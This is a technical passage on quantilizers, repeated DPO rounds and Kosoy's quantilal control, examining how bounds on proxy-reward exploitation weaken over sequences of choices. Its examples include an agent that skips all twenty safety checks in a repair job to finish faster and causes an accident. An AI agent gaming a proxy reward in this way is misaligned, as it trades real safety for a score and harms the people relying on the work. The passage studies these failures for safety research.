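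For broad training, Matrenok and colleagues recommend a few rounds at a larger β, each with fresh samples from the latest model. They cite the Llama 3 models, which went through several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1 with an updated reference. They prove that N rounds at β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r̂/β) and N rounds therefore multiply them by exp(N × r̂/β).

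The proof needs the reward to stay fixed, and a quantile reward changes if developers recompute the quantiles under the new reference. Elsewhere in the same paper, Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference when the model has improved so far that the old quantiles say little. In that case the highest-ranked answer again has a quantile of 1 and gains another factor of about 1/β. The total ratio is then 1/βᴺ instead of N/β. The running example shows how quickly the two versions diverge at β = 0.1:

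| Rounds | Exploits, quantiles fixed | Largest ratio | Exploits, quantiles recomputed | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 20 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 30 | 61% | 1,000 |

With fixed quantiles, the gap between two top answers eventually becomes too small to guide training well. Recomputing the quantiles restores that signal and the geometric growth of exact truncation. A developer who recomputes them should therefore choose β as if the effects of the rounds multiplied.

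### Sequences of choices

An agent that truncates each of T independent choices at q can make a sequence of T actions q^(−T) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For q = 0.5 and T = 20, that is 2²⁰, or about a million times as likely.

Suppose a repair job includes twenty optional checks, and a person independently skips each one with probability one half. Skipping a check raises the proxy reward because the job finishes sooner. Skipping a few checks does no harm, but skipping all twenty causes an accident. A person skips all twenty about once in a million jobs. An agent that truncates every choice at q = 0.5 skips all twenty on every job, even though it makes each individual choice at most twice as often as a person would.

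The agent could instead truncate whole *trajectories*, meaning complete sequences of actions. At q = 0.5 it would choose at random from the half of all jobs with the most skipped checks. It would skip 11.8 checks on average, compared with a person's 10, and cause about two accidents in a million jobs. The ordinary bound applies again because the whole trajectory counts as one output.

At the same q, truncating each step and truncating whole trajectories generate the same number of actions on average, because the first draws 1/q candidates for each of T steps and the second draws 1/q trajectories of T steps. But truncating trajectories gains much less reward. Matching the agent that skips every check would require searching through about a million trajectories. An agent that acts in the world also can't carry out a trajectory and then discard it, so truncating trajectories requires a simulator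 or a good enough model of the consequences.

MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose an agent plays T independent games, and scores in each are evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Truncating every game at q = 0.1 gives an average score of 0.95 per game but allows a density ratio of 10ᵀ over the whole sequence. Truncating the whole sequence at q = 0.1 keeps the ratio at 10, but high and low scores largely cancel over many games, so even the top tenth of sequences has a mean score per game of only 0.61 for 20 games and 0.55 for 100. As T grows, this mean approaches the reference policy's average of 0.5.

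The difficulty disappears if hidden costs add up across games and each game's cost depends only on what happens in that game. Truncation then multiplies each game's expected cost by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies the total by at most 1/q, however many games there are. Taylor considered independent games of this kind. A system that answers unrelated questions for different users roughly meets these conditions. The stock-market agent from MIRI's announcement does not, because a position built up over many ordinary-looking days can cause the crash.

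The effect of repeated truncation also depends on the score used at each step. If the agent ranks its actions by how well they serve a distant goal, a series of ordinary-looking moves can carry out a plan that no person would have made. This can be useful in chess, where a program that always picks among the better moves people plausibly make could beat all of those people, even though each move looks human. If a person instead scores the position reached after each short stretch of play, the agent can select only for what that person can recognise as good. This makes the agent somewhat weaker, but its moves are less likely to serve a purpose the person hasn't noticed.

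### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* limits how often the agent visits each state, which is a compromise between truncating single steps and truncating whole trajectories. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, with states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and here a proxy reward r̂(s) for every state s.

Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with later steps given less weight. Each state also has a hidden penalty P(s) ≥ 0, whose mean under the reference policy is at most 1, and a number η sets the size of the penalty. The quantilal policy has the best guaranteed result over all such penalties:

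maximise over π the minimum over P of Σ Z_π(s) × [r̂(s) − ηP(s)].

In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that π visits most often relative to the reference policy. Setting P(s) = 1/Z_ref(s) there and 0 elsewhere gives a mean of exactly 1 under the reference policy, and a mean equal to the largest visit ratio under π. The problem therefore becomes

maximise Σ Z_π(s) r̂(s) − η × max Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s),

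where the maximum runs over all states. This has the same form as the guaranteed true reward G(q) for a single decision, with η as the mean hidden cost and the largest visit ratio in place of 1/q. If the agent could choose any distribution over states, the solution would be to truncate the reference distribution over states. The possible moves restrict which distributions it can reach, so in general no simple top fraction describes the result.

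As in ordinary optimal control, the agent needs to know only the current state and the time, or only the state if the discount rate is constant. Kosoy also gives an algorithm that finds the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Like a quantilizer, the agent may have to randomise. Its guaranteed value is at least that of the reference policy, because it can always imitate that policy.

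The guarantee covers only costs that add up over states, so much depends on what a state records. In the repair job, suppose a state records only whether the agent skipped the latest check. An agent that skips every check is always in the "skipped" state, while a person is in it half the time, so the largest visit ratio is 2 and the penalty barely discourages the agent's plan. The guarantee doesn't cover the accident, because the accident isn't a cost of any single state in this description. If the state also records how many checks the agent has skipped so far, the state with twenty skips has a visit ratio of about a million, and the penalty strongly discourages the plan.

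Designers could include the full history in every state, which would cover any harm that builds up over time. But the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the task, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states would no longer help. Kosoy's method also assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities, and she leaves unknown and partly hidden environments to later work. A language-model agent that browses websites or edits a large code base works in an unknown, partly hidden environment with far too many states to list.
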